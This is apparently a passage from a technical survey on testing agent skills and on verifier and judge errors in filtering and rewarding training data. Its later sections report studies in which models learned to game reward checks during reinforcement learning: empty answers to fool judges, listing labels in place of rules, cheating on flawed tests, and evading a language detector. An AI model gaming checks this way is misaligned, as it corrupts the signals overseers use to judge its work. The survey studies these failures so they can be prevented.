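Removing a skill after one failure could discard good skills, because agents also fail for reasons unrelated to the skill. If an agent completes 60% of tasks with a good skill and 40% with a bad one, a rule that removes about 80% of bad skills and no more than 5% of good ones would need roughly 40 uses of each skill. Over those 40 uses, a bad skill would cause about eight more failures than a good one. Testing a library of 50 skills would take about 2,000 tasks if each task used one skill and all skills were used equally. Rarely used skills would take much longer to test.

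Finding the skill that caused a failure is even harder when skills depend on one another. If a skill for making an iron pickaxe calls a faulty skill for mining iron, the failure may count against both. Removing the mining skill also breaks every other program that calls it. A developer can test the mining skill separately, but this kind of test would have been useful before the skill was admitted.

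Skills whose mistakes are hard to undo need strict checks before they enter the library, even if the system is good at removing bad skills later. A web agent with a faulty purchasing skill may buy the wrong item the first time it uses the skill, and removing the skill afterwards won't undo the purchase. Learning from failures in use is more acceptable in a game, where the agent can lose a fight and start again.

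Later use can't correct false negatives, because the agent never uses a skill that the gate rejected. A rejected skill can enter the library only if the model proposes it again. *Voyager* allows for this by letting the agent return to failed tasks later. *CODE-SHARP* shows the language model failed proposals when asking for new ones. This can prevent wasted effort, but it may also make the model less likely to propose a good skill that the gate rejected by mistake.

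## Admitting written skills

Many skills contain no code to run. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 59.9% of 767,430 published skills consisted of a single file of instructions. The file opens with a name and a short description, which the agent uses to decide whether to load the rest. A skill for writing reference lists, for example, might explain how to order the authors' names and what to do when a source has no date.

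Such a file has no single correct version, because two descriptions of the same procedure can differ in wording and detail and may both work. The agent combines the instructions with what its model learned in training, so the same file can give one model a rule it lacked and distract another from a better method it would otherwise have used. Agent Skill Induction could rerun a new function on a website, but a written skill produces output only through an agent that has read it.

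A written skill can be tested in three ways. A program can check the file's structure, a language-model judge can read it, or an agent can attempt the same tasks with and without it. The first two take little compute because no agent has to run. The third comes closest to measuring what a developer wants to know, but it requires suitable tasks, a way to grade them and many runs.

### Checking and reading the file

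*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes ACES, a system that applied all three tests at NVIDIA. The evaluation began with 145 skills from company repositories and public catalogues. About 50 rules check for features such as a description of suitable length, a section on limitations and some mention of errors. A skill loses points for each violation and needs at least 70 out of 100 to pass. Although 97.9% of the skills had no section on limitations, 94.5% passed, but only 48.9% scored 80 or more.

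A judge then scored each file on at least nine qualities, including the clarity of its instructions and whether a realistic request would lead an agent to use it. The judge passed 86.2% of the files. A judge can catch empty advice that satisfies a rule, such as "Handle errors appropriately", which mentions errors but doesn't tell the agent what to do about them. The verdict depends on the judge's leniency. The strictest and most lenient of three judges ranked the skills similarly, but their scores differed by about 1.5 points out of 10.

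The rules' and the judge's rankings of the skills had a correlation of only 0.14, even though the judge received the rules' results before scoring. The skills' structural scores were close together, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so a few minor deductions could change a skill's rank considerably.

Both scores could still be useful despite their low correlation with each other. The rules might detect missing information while the judge detects unclear advice, and both faults could make an agent fail. Two uncorrelated scores can each correlate with a third quantity at up to 0.71. To find out whether the scores predict a skill's usefulness, Kevin and colleagues had to measure usefulness separately.

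### Running an agent with and without the skill

In a paired test, the agent attempts each task with the skill and without it, while the model, the grading and any other available skills stay the same. The skill's lift is

lift = (average score with the skill) − (average score without it).

Comparing attempts at the same task prevents an easy set of tasks from making a skill look good. It also separates the skill's contribution from the agent's own ability.

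Kevin and colleagues used four agent programs to obtain 947 scored pairs for 58 skills. The average composite score was 0.5326 without the skill and 0.7460 with it, a lift of 0.2134. Lift was positive in 72.8% of pairs, zero in 18.1% and negative in 9.2%. The composite gives equal weight to six measures, three of which rely on a model's judgement. The security figure below comes from the composite and the other five measures.

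| Measure | Graded by | Mean lift |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the skill and following its workflow | Rules | 0.326 |
| Showing the behaviours the skill's author listed | Model | 0.298 |
| Avoiding irrelevant skills and wasted actions | Rules | 0.276 |
| Achieving the goal | Model | 0.217 |
| Accuracy of the final response | Model | 0.143 |
| Security | Rules | 0.02 |

Part of this lift comes from how it is measured. An agent without the skill can't read it, so it can lose points on the first measure even if it solves the task perfectly. Kevin and colleagues therefore also report an outcome-only lift of 0.1799, the average of the lifts in goal achievement and accuracy. Even this figure may favour the skill, because one of the five questions behind the accuracy score is whether the agent identified the correct skill. If agents always earned that point with the skill and never without it, that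 question alone would add 0.2 to the accuracy lift, more than the 0.143 measured.

Subtracting one score from the other cancels some of the model graders' errors, such as scoring every attempt 0.1 too high. It would not cancel a preference for answers that follow a recognisable procedure, because the skill makes such answers more common. Kevin and colleagues did not measure how well the graders agreed with people or with each other on these runs.

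For the 62 skills that could be compared, the correlation between document score and lift was −0.018 for the structural rules and −0.027 for the judge, with 95% intervals from about −0.27 to 0.23. These intervals are consistent with a weak relationship but not a strong one. Random variation in the measured lift may also have hidden part of a relationship, and the sample included few badly structured skills. A document check may still be an easy way to reject broken files, but it would be a poor way to choose among skills like these.

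Expert readers can misjudge skills too. *VeriSkill* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that prepare programs for formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets its specification. An expert with seven years of experience approved published skills for two verification tools, Dafny and Frama-C, and wrote one for a third, VeriFast. With these skills, Claude Code's success rate fell from 14.0% to 7.7% on Dafny and from 38.0% to 24.3% on VeriFast, but rose slightly on Frama-C, from 56.9% to 58.2%.

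### Skills that agents write for themselves

SkillsBench grades 87 tasks with programmatic tests instead of model graders. Across 18 combinations of model and agent program, curated skills raised the pass rate by 16.6 percentage points on average. In three of these combinations, Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills and use them without any vetting. Pass rates with these skills were 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than with no skill, while curated skills raised pass rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points in the same combinations.

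The average loss of 1.3 points mentioned earlier comes from the February 2026 version of the benchmark, in which the agent wrote down useful knowledge and then solved the task itself. In the current version, one session writes the skill and is told not to solve the task. A fresh session then receives the finished files without the first session's reasoning, so any step the writer forgot to explain is lost. This is a better test of a reusable skill, but it may not account for the whole difference in results, because the models and some of the tasks also changed.

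The new design is also flawed because both sessions in the Claude Code runs used the same working environment, so files left by the writer could affect the solver. Li and colleagues also note that an agent may fail to find a good skill, so the losses don't measure the quality of the writing alone.

A typical library would probably see smaller gains from curated skills, because Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by quality and rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance. Even so, curated skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some prescribed an unnecessarily complex method, and others replaced an approach that already worked better.

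Very thorough skills were also less useful. Compact and standard-length skills raised pass rates by 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones raised them by only 0.7. Different tasks used different skills, so length may not be the cause. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about rubrics that reward completeness, as two criteria in the ACES judge's rubric do.

### A test that allows repeated looks

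Paired results vary by chance, so a gate also needs a rule for when the evidence is sufficient. An ordinary significance test assumes a number of tasks fixed in advance. If a developer checks the result after every task and stops as soon as it looks significant, a useless skill gets many chances to pass. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) reports simulations in which this practice admitted useless skills 20.0% to 34.5% of the time, although the test's nominal error rate was 5%.

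Their alternative works like a series of bets that the skill will help. Let *D* be 1 if the agent passes a task only with the skill, −1 if it passes only without it, and 0 if the results are the same. Starting from 1, the gambler's wealth after *n* tasks is

*K* = (1 + *λD*₁/2) × (1 + *λD*₂/2) × … × (1 + *λDₙ*/2),

where *λ* is the size of the bet. If *λ* is 0.5, each win multiplies the wealth by 1.25, each loss multiplies it by 0.75 and a tie leaves it unchanged.

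If the skill is useless, wins and losses are equally likely and the expected wealth stays at 1. The wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so a gate that admits skills at 20 admits a useless one no more than 5% of the time, however often someone checks the wealth. With *λ* at 0.5, a skill needs 14 wins in a row to reach 20. The recommended version combines many bet sizes and needs only seven. A second bet, in the opposite direction, ends the exam early when the lift is very probably below 5 points.

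Authors can also resubmit a skill after editing it slightly. In the simulations, a useless skill that could be resubmitted 20 times passed the betting test 42.4% of the time. To prevent this, the gate divides the 5% among all attempts, allowing about 2.2% for the first, 0.7% for the second and 0.4% for the third. The wealth needed to pass rises from 20 to about 46 on the first attempt and 139 on the second. This reduced the useless skill's pass rate from 42.4% to 2.4%, but it only works if the library detects resubmissions, even those under another author's name.

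The gate generates the tasks from a random number that doesn't exist until the author has submitted the skill, to keep the author from writing the answers into it. Chettupalli and Dingari tested this with a skill that contained answers to 300 public examples, and it gave no measurable advantage. The gate must also run the tasks with and without the skill at the same time. When the simulation compared new runs with stored ones from before a model update, every statistical rule admitted useless skills at least 65% of the time, because the model's improvement was counted as an effect of the skill.

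This protection requires many tasks. Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that certifying a typical helpful SkillsBench skill would take 56 paired tasks, or 135 with a correction for testing a whole library. SkillsBench has only 18 pairs per skill. A one-time analysis of the finished benchmark supported 21 of the 87 skills, but a sequential gate that tested the skills as they arrived would admit only 2.4 on average. A rejection can therefore mean only that there was too little evidence. The estimates are rough because they treat results from different models on the same task as if they came from different tasks.

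### Mathematics skills that lowered scores

Chettupalli and Dingari also ran the gate with two real models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. With both models, the gate admitted all three published skills for writing tasks, which covered reference lists, news style and descriptions of code changes. Haiku passed 71 of 72 tasks with the reference-list skill and 61 without it.

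Published mathematics skills did worse. The questions came from a Google DeepMind generator and involved either deciding whether a number was prime or dividing large numbers. The table shows the change in pass rate, in percentage points, at the end of each exam.

| Skill | Haiku 5.5 | Nemotron 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| math-teacher (published) | −7.3 | −9.2 |
| math-help (published) | −5.0 | −2.9 |
| Math.Skill (published) | −18.8 | −19.6 |
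| General work habits (placebo) | −5.6 | −11.3 |
| Deliberately wrong shortcuts | −31.0 | +5.7 |

The gate rejected all three published skills with both models. The placebo, which contained no mathematics, also lowered scores, so some of the harm may have come from giving the model extra text to follow. The measured losses are probably somewhat too large, because an exam is more likely to end early during a run of bad results. The rejections show that the skills were unlikely to raise the pass rate by 5 points or more, but they don't prove that the skills did harm.

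The deliberately wrong skill lowered Haiku's score but raised Nemotron's. Without it, Nemotron reached its 16,000-token limit in 35% of its answers. The skill contained an instruction to use short rules instead of long calculations, and with the skill only 1% of answers reached the limit. Finishing more answers apparently raised Nemotron's score by more than the false rules lowered it.

The gate did not admit this skill either, because after 600 pairs the evidence was still compatible with a small loss. In simulations that assumed the measured gain of 5.7 points was the true gain, the gate admitted the skill within 2,000 pairs 81% of the time. Chettupalli and Dingari argue that the gate should admit the skill once the evidence is strong enough, because it measures improvement and not the author's intent. That is reasonable if the model's token limit never changes. With a higher limit, Nemotron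 might finish its calculations without the skill's help, and the skill would then contribute only its false rules.

### What a measured gain certifies

When a skill passes the exam, its text has raised one agent's pass rate on tasks from one source. The instructions may still be incorrect, and they may not be what caused the improvement. In the news-style exam, the gate also admitted a placebo that gave general advice about journalism but none of the style rules that the test graded. Haiku passed 9 of 44 tasks with the placebo and 1 without it. Chettupalli and Dingari think the advice reminded the model of conventions it already knew. The improvement was real, but a developer who wanted the missing rules would still need a different skill.

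The exam is also a poor measure of the size of the gain. Since it stops when results look good, the estimate at that point is usually too high. In simulations with a true gain of 5 points, the average estimate among admitted skills was about 8 points, or 67% too high. A developer who needs a reliable figure can continue the exam after admitting the skill.

The gain may not carry over to another agent or a newer model. Kevin and colleagues measured an average lift of 0.36 with the agent program OpenCode and 0.09 with Terminus-2, although they tested somewhat different sets of skills with each. When they changed the model inside Codex, the lift shrank with GPT-5.5 because the agent already did well without the skills. An update can therefore make an admitted skill unnecessary, which is a reason to repeat the test.

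The other skills in a library also affect test results. Kevin and colleagues varied the number of skills an agent could see. Lift hardly changed between 1 and 20 skills, but average running time rose from 258 to 451 seconds. With 50 skills, average running time reached 1,290 seconds and the pass rate with the skill under test fell to 0.55. A developer with a large library should test a new skill alongside the others as well as by itself.

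A helpful skill can be unsafe. In one test, Kevin and colleagues planted a fake access key in the material that a skill was supposed to clean. The agent removed the key from the final file but left it in an intermediate one. The run got full marks on the standard measures of accuracy and goal completion, and only a separate check of the intermediate files found the key. This is a single run, but it shows why a security check should be able to block a skill regardless of its lift.

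### Testing edits before admission

Developers can use the same approach for changes to an existing skill. VeriSkill revises the skills of agents that prepare programs for formal verification. After a failure, a model decides whether the skill caused it, groups similar failures and writes a more general lesson into the skill. The agent then retries the failed tasks and attempts similar ones that weren't used to write the lesson. If the new version doesn't do better, the model revises the edit and the agent tries again.

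If an edit passes these trials, the agent attempts a separate set of validation tasks as a final check, and the new version replaces the old one only if more of the tasks succeed. The agent's output must also preserve what the original programs do, because otherwise the agent could make a program easier to verify by deleting the difficult part.

Removing the cycle of trials and revisions lowered success on Dafny from 57.3% to 36.0%. Jia and colleagues call this version "without executable validation", but its edits still had to pass the final gate. The 21.3-point drop therefore measures the value of testing and revising edits before that gate, not the effect of admitting edits without running them. The experiment used only one verification tool and one model, Claude Opus 4.8.

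The final gate may have been too weak to make up for the missing trials. It had about 20 validation tasks for Dafny, and a single extra success was enough to pass. If an edit changes nothing and the agent has a 50% chance of success on every attempt, the new version will still beat the old one about 44% of the time when the agent tries each task once with each version. Real results are probably more repeatable, but a developer should still require a larger gain or use more tasks.

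*EVISKILL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests each skill edit on the part of the trajectory that prompted it. It restores the situation just before the problem and lets the agent continue with the edited skill. A language-model judge compares the old and new attempts, then accepts the edit, rejects it or sends it back for revision. The judge has the agent's actions as evidence, but a lenient judge could still accept a bad edit. As in VeriSkill, accepted edits must then raise the score on a validation set.

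Of the edits that had looked reasonable, replay initially failed to support 20.7% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and about 42% on each of two other benchmarks. Without replay, final accuracy averaged over three GPT models was lower on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Loss without replay |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 2.49 points |
| AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps) | 4.56 points |
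| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 2.85 points |

These losses are modest, about 10 of 402 attempts on ALFWorld and 23 of 504 on AppWorld. This study also kept the final validation gate, so neither study measures what happens when a system admits edits without running them.

A validation gate can also reject good edits when it tests several together, because one harmful edit can outweigh the rest. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep any edit from a rejected group that still works in a separate replay. Of 96 such edits, 72.9% later entered an accepted skill. Some of these may have been weak, because the system admits retained and new edits together whenever the combined version passes.

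The other methods in Zhou and colleagues' comparison suggest that a validation score alone is not enough. SkillOpt, which makes limited edits and keeps those that raise a validation score, did better than no skill in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark in the main results. EvoSkill also selects skills by validation, but did worse than no skill in three of the 12, scoring 21.8 points lower on ScienceWorld with GPT-5.5. They differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show whether the size of the edits or the details of the validation caused the gap.

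## Filtering and rewarding training examples

A developer can delete a faulty skill from a library, but a bad training example changes the model itself, and its effect is much harder to remove. In training, a developer can either use a gate once to filter a fixed set of examples and train on those that pass, or run the gate throughout and reward the model whenever the gate accepts its output. The same gate errors can have very different effects in the two cases, because fixed examples don't adapt to the gate, while a rewarded model learns to produce output that the gate accepts.

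In the invented iron-ore table, the gate accepted 51 attempts, 15 of them bad. Suppose three of those 15 took the ore from a chest instead of mining it. If the developer trains once on the accepted attempts, 6% of the examples show ore being taken from a chest, however long training lasts. If the gate supplies rewards instead, taking ore from a chest gets the same reward as mining it. Where chests are easy to find, taking ore from them also succeeds more often than mining, so the model is rewarded for it more often and tries it more.

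### Rejection sampling

The usual way to filter a fixed set of examples is rejection sampling. A model generates several answers to each question, the gate discards those that fail, and the developer trains the same model or a different one to reproduce the rest. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that scores the answers and keeps only the highest-scoring ones.

If a model gives the answer *y* to a question with probability *P*(*y*), that answer's share of the accepted data is

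*P*(*y*) × *V*(*y*) / *s*,

where *V*(*y*) is 1 if the gate accepts *y* and 0 if it doesn't, and *s* is the share of answers that the gate accepts. The formula shows that filtering can make an answer more common but can't produce one that the model never gives. It also favours easy questions. If a model answers each question eight times, an easy question might contribute seven accepted answers and a hard one only one. A limit on the number of accepted answers per question reduces this imbalance.

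A developer can measure the value of a filter by comparing the filtered set with a random sample of the same size from all the candidates. Keeping the size equal separates the effect of cleaner data from the effect of having less of it. Comparing the filtered set with the complete unfiltered set also shows whether the filter is worth using.

### A judge as the only filter

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) made a similar comparison using agent trajectories. The goal was to train an agent that hands parts of a task to other agents and decides which tools and files each may use. The model GLM-5.2 wrote tasks based on published skills, carried them out and judged the resulting trajectories. A trajectory passed only if the agent had completed the task, respected the permissions, actually used the skill and worked in a natural way.

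The judge accepted 2,871 of 4,413 trajectories, or 65%. The most common fault was an incorrect or incomplete result, which it found in 895 trajectories. To test the judge, the researchers gave GPT-6 Sol the same information about 100 randomly chosen trajectories, and the two models agreed on 91% of the verdicts.

This figure measures agreement between the two models, not the judge's accuracy. Neither model's verdicts were compared with human labels or a programmatic check, so the filter's precision and recall are unknown. If both models accept about 65% of trajectories, they would agree on about 55% by chance, which makes Cohen's kappa about 0.8. That is good agreement, but the models may share errors, as the panels of judges described earlier did. The choice of judge also matters somewhat, since 9% disagreement would affect about 400 verdicts in the full set.

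The models trained on the filter's output provide better evidence for the filter. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on ClawArena-Team, a separate benchmark that tests how well a model manages other agents. Permission precision is the share of granted permissions that the task required.

| Training data | Tasks completed | Tool permission precision | File permission precision | Combined score |
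|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 59.9% | 35.4% | 30.8 |
| Trajectories without filtering | 49.2% | 57.7% | 30.5% | 32.8 |
| Filtered trajectories | 56.6% | 73.3% | 59.5% | 44.6 |
| Trajectories with the permissions deleted | 40.7% | 50.9% | 27.0% | 24.5 |

Training raised the combined score by 13.8 points with the filter and by only 2.0 without it. The unfiltered trajectories were selected at random, which suggests that the two sets were the same size, although the paper doesn't state this outright. By the judge's count, about 35% of a random selection would be faulty, which was apparently enough to cancel most of the benefit of training. The table has no error bars, and the combined score exaggerates the difference somewhat because it multiplies task completion by the average of four other measures. But file permission precision nearly doubled with the filter, and the judge had no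 part in grading the benchmark.

In the last row, every training trajectory has the same fault: the agent creates other agents without specifying their permissions. A model trained on these trajectories did worse than one with no extra training.

A weak verifier may be more useful for weighting examples than for discarding them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model had no reference answers, so it voted among its own answers and used the most common one as the label. Giving some votes more weight based on a verifier with only 25–39% precision improved results for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the same verifier to exclude votes made results worse.

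### Repeated rounds of selection

Developers can repeat rejection sampling, using the newly trained model to generate the next batch. Mistakes may then build up, because each model learns from the previous model's mistakes that the gate accepted. A simple calculation shows how accurate the gate must be to prevent this.

Assume that a newly trained model produces good and bad work in the same proportions as its training data. Each round of selection then multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by *R*/*F*, where *R* is the gate's recall and *F* its false positive rate. Assume also that training introduces new mistakes, which multiply the odds by some factor *d* below 1. Quality doesn't decline as long as

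*d* × *R* / *F* ≥ 1.

If the odds would halve in each round without a gate, *d* is 0.5 and *R*/*F* must be at least 2 to prevent a decline. The GPT-4o judge for web tasks has a ratio of 5.4, so it would prevent one even though about 30% of what it accepts can be bad. The MATH-500 judge with a ratio of 1.84 would not.

Results are worse if the gate always accepts one kind of bad work. Suppose 40% of iron-ore attempts are good, 58% are ordinary failures and 2% use a chest. The gate accepts 90% of the good attempts, 10% of the ordinary failures and all of the chest attempts, so its false positive rate starts at 13%. The table shows the mix of attempts after each round if training adds no new mistakes.

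| Rounds | Good | Ordinary failure | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 58% | 2% |
| 1 | 82% | 13% | 5% |
| 3 | 93% | under 1% | 6% |
| 10 | 87% | under 1% | 13% |
| 20 | 71% | under 1% | 29% |
| 30 | 46% | under 1% | 54% |

The model improves quickly for three rounds, because the gate removes almost all the ordinary failures, and then it gets worse. The gate passes every chest attempt but rejects one good attempt in ten, so the ratio of chest attempts to good ones rises every round. Thirty rounds would be a lot for rejection sampling, but reinforcement learning updates a model hundreds of times, in smaller steps.

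Filtering can also narrow the training data even when every example it accepts is good. The checker mentioned earlier rejected about half of the correct answers to the hardest problems but almost none of those to the easiest. Each round of filtering with it would nearly halve the ratio of hard to easy problems, leaving the ratio at about 14% of its original value after three rounds. A developer can limit this narrowing by starting every round from the same set of questions.

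### Why random errors scale the learning signal

In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to repeat the ones with higher rewards. A common method for language models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times. The gate gives each answer a reward *r* of 1 or 0, and the method computes the answer's advantage:

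*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the gate accepts two of eight answers, the accepted ones have an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Now suppose the gate makes random errors, which depend only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer earns an average reward of *R*, or one minus the false negative rate. A wrong answer earns an average of *F*. GRPO subtracts the same group mean from both, so the model can only learn from the difference between them:

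*J* = *R* − *F* = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

*J*, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect gate and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2. *J* is the difference, 0.7, so the gap in reward between correct and wrong answers is 70% of what a perfect gate would give.

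Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, also account for the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, *σ*, which makes the signal *J*/*σ*. If half the answers are wrong, a perfect gate gives a signal of 1/0.5, or 2. The gate in the example gives 0.7/0.497, or about 1.41. In their simplest model, the share of wrong answers *p* changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −*η* × (*J*/*σ*) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

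where *η* is the learning rate. If *J* is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero, and if *J* is negative it rises towards one. Random errors therefore change the speed of learning but not where it ends, as long as *J* stays above zero. At a *J* of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps.

By this measure, the GPT-4o judge for web tasks would give a better reward than the official rules. *J* is about 0.68 for the judge and 0.51 for the rules, even though the rules have higher precision. But the formula assumes random errors, and the judge often errs by accepting an agent's false claims, which an agent can learn to make.

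### Testing the theory with random errors

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly changed the test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. The table shows the average of five runs after two passes through the training problems.

| *J* | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
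| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever *J* was positive and almost stopped solving problems when it was slightly negative. After 1,410 training steps, the two runs with a *J* of 0.3 were still about 5 and 6 points behind the run with correct rewards, so the results don't show that the noisy runs would eventually catch up.

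These two rows also show that false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same *J*, though the difference is only 1.4 points. Rad and colleagues relate this to their formula for the last stage of learning, but that formula predicts faster progress without false negatives, which is the opposite of what they found. The early stage explains the result better. The model got most problems wrong at first, so with a high false positive rate it received many undeserved rewards, which raised *σ* and weakened the signal. If the model had solved every problem 12.8% of the time, the initial signal would have been 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. These values assume a very large number of answers per question. With eight, as in the experiment, the difference is smaller but in the same direction.

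Other studies show that models can tolerate many random errors, but that the theory sometimes fails. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which Qwen2.5-7B trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, while correct rewards raised it to 75.9%. With 50% reversed, where *J* is zero, the model didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

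Developers often add a penalty during training for moving far from the original model. The reward and penalty then balance at a point that depends on *J*, so random errors can lower the model's final accuracy as well as slow its training. In one study with such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the noise. The theory also doesn't apply to problems the model never solves, because the model produces no correct answers to reward.

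### Errors that a model can learn to cause

A model can't learn to trigger the gate's random errors, because nothing in its answers affects them. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the answer, such as its format, its wording or its distance from the correct number. If the gate wrongly accepts answers with that feature, the model can earn more reward by producing the feature more often. The false positive rate measured before training then soon becomes outdated.

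In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied how checker errors affect training, using arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker and built errors into it, so they always knew which answers were correct. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps. Both models began with about 20% of answers correct and reached about 90% with the perfect checker.

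Random errors mostly delayed learning. Two kinds of systematic false positive did more damage:

- **Accepting near misses.** This checker accepted a wrong answer if it was close enough to the correct one, like a much looser version of the numeric tolerance described earlier. Within about 50 steps, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100%. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so the models had nothing more to learn from and their accuracy levelled off.
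- **Accepting a certain word.** This checker accepted any answer that contained the word, even if the result was wrong. With one word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. With another, it fell to 0.6%.

The two words had such different effects because they appeared in different kinds of answers. The models could fit the first word into otherwise correct working, but the second tended to appear in answers where the model stopped calculating and made up a result, so rewarding that word also rewarded making up results.

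To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a feature as

*C* = average of *A*\* over the answers that have the feature,

where *A*\* is the advantage an answer would have with correct rewards. For example, if two of four answers are right, *A*\* is 1 for the right ones and −1 for the wrong ones. A feature that appears in both right answers and one wrong answer has a *C* of about 0.33. If it appears in both wrong answers and one right answer, *C* is about −0.33.

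In tests with many short phrases, a common phrase with a negative *C* usually led to collapse, and one with a positive *C* led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative *C* tended to disappear, because the correct rewards discouraged them before the model could learn to exploit them. For a known weakness, a developer could estimate *C* before training, but only with a sample of correctly labeled answers.

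The clearest evidence that the overall error rate can be misleading comes from a variation on the near-miss checker. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, keeping only those on one side of the correct value. This checker made strictly fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. The original range extended to both sides of the correct answer, while the one-sided range seems to have pushed the models towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

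False negatives were much less harmful, even when they were extremely common. One checker rejected every correct answer in English, so its false negative rate began close to 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to fool the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. They could improve because they still had a way to get correct answers accepted. If a checker rejects every answer to some type of question, the model can't learn anything from those questions.

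### Exploitation of real gates

Real judges can fail in the same way as these artificial checkers. Some accept empty answers, and a model can learn to exploit this during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which five of ten training runs against one judge collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to give empty answers. The other five runs didn't collapse, even though they used the same judge and the same kind of problems, so a single successful run doesn't prove that a judge is safe.

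Models can also exploit programmatic checks. In another cited study, models had to find a logical rule that explained a set of examples, but the program checked only whether they labelled the examples correctly. Some trained models listed the labels one by one instead of finding the rule. From about step 250, their rewards diverged from their real performance.

Training on filtered data can prepare a model to exploit a check later. In one experiment, models first trained on a fixed set in which 1.2% of the examples showed cheating on the tests. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of six models began cheating within 100 steps and their real performance collapsed. Without the first stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their real performance only levelled off. The cheating carried over from the first stage disappeared when the researchers chose examples by real success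 instead of by the flawed tests. A small share of bad examples may therefore be harmless if the model gets no further training, but harmful if reinforcement learning follows and uses the same check to assign rewards.

### Leaky tests with little effect

Not every systematic false positive is exploitable. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 MBPP tasks, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the much larger set of extra tests in MBPP+. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds, for 400 steps each, and used extra tests to score both copies on 292 other tasks.

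The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On the held-out tasks, the copy trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). The leaky tests made training look more successful than it was, but did little or no measurable harm to the model.

Developers should be careful about relying on this result. Both copies improved by only about two points on average, so a true difference of 0.74 points would be more than a third of the gain. The extra tests also reject some correct code, so the experiment compares a lenient gate with one that is sometimes too strict.

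The model apparently didn't learn to exploit the leaks. The share of false positives among the rewarded programs stayed flat during training and didn't grow in a longer run of 800 steps. The untrained model already made most of the characteristic mistakes that the tests rewarded. In the task with the most persistent leak, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different, so the model hadn't settled on one trick.

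A likely reason is that each leak was specific to one task. A function that handles leap years incorrectly may pass weak tests on a leap-year task, but the same mistake earns nothing on a sorting task. In the arithmetic experiment, however, a single word earned a reward on every question. Zhang's three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models or models trained for longer might still learn to exploit leaky tests.

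In Zhang's sample of programs from before training, described earlier, the share of a task's passing programs that failed the extra tests also predicted the share of its rewards that later went to false positives (rank correlation 0.80). In tasks with a known leak, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% in the other tasks.

Wrong reference answers can do more damage. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced correct references in mathematics with the model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of them lowered the average score across five benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. The reward pushed the model towards mistakes it already tended to make, although there was still no single trick that would pass every question.

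### Does a more accurate gate train a better model?

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics using rewards from judges of different accuracy, which compared each answer with a reference. The table gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench and effect on the trained model, as Gupta and Joshi interpret the results. Each question in VerifyBench has one right and one wrong answer, so *J* equals twice the accuracy minus one.

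| Judge | Accuracy | *J* | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | Worse than before training |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | Worse than before training |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | Better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | Better |

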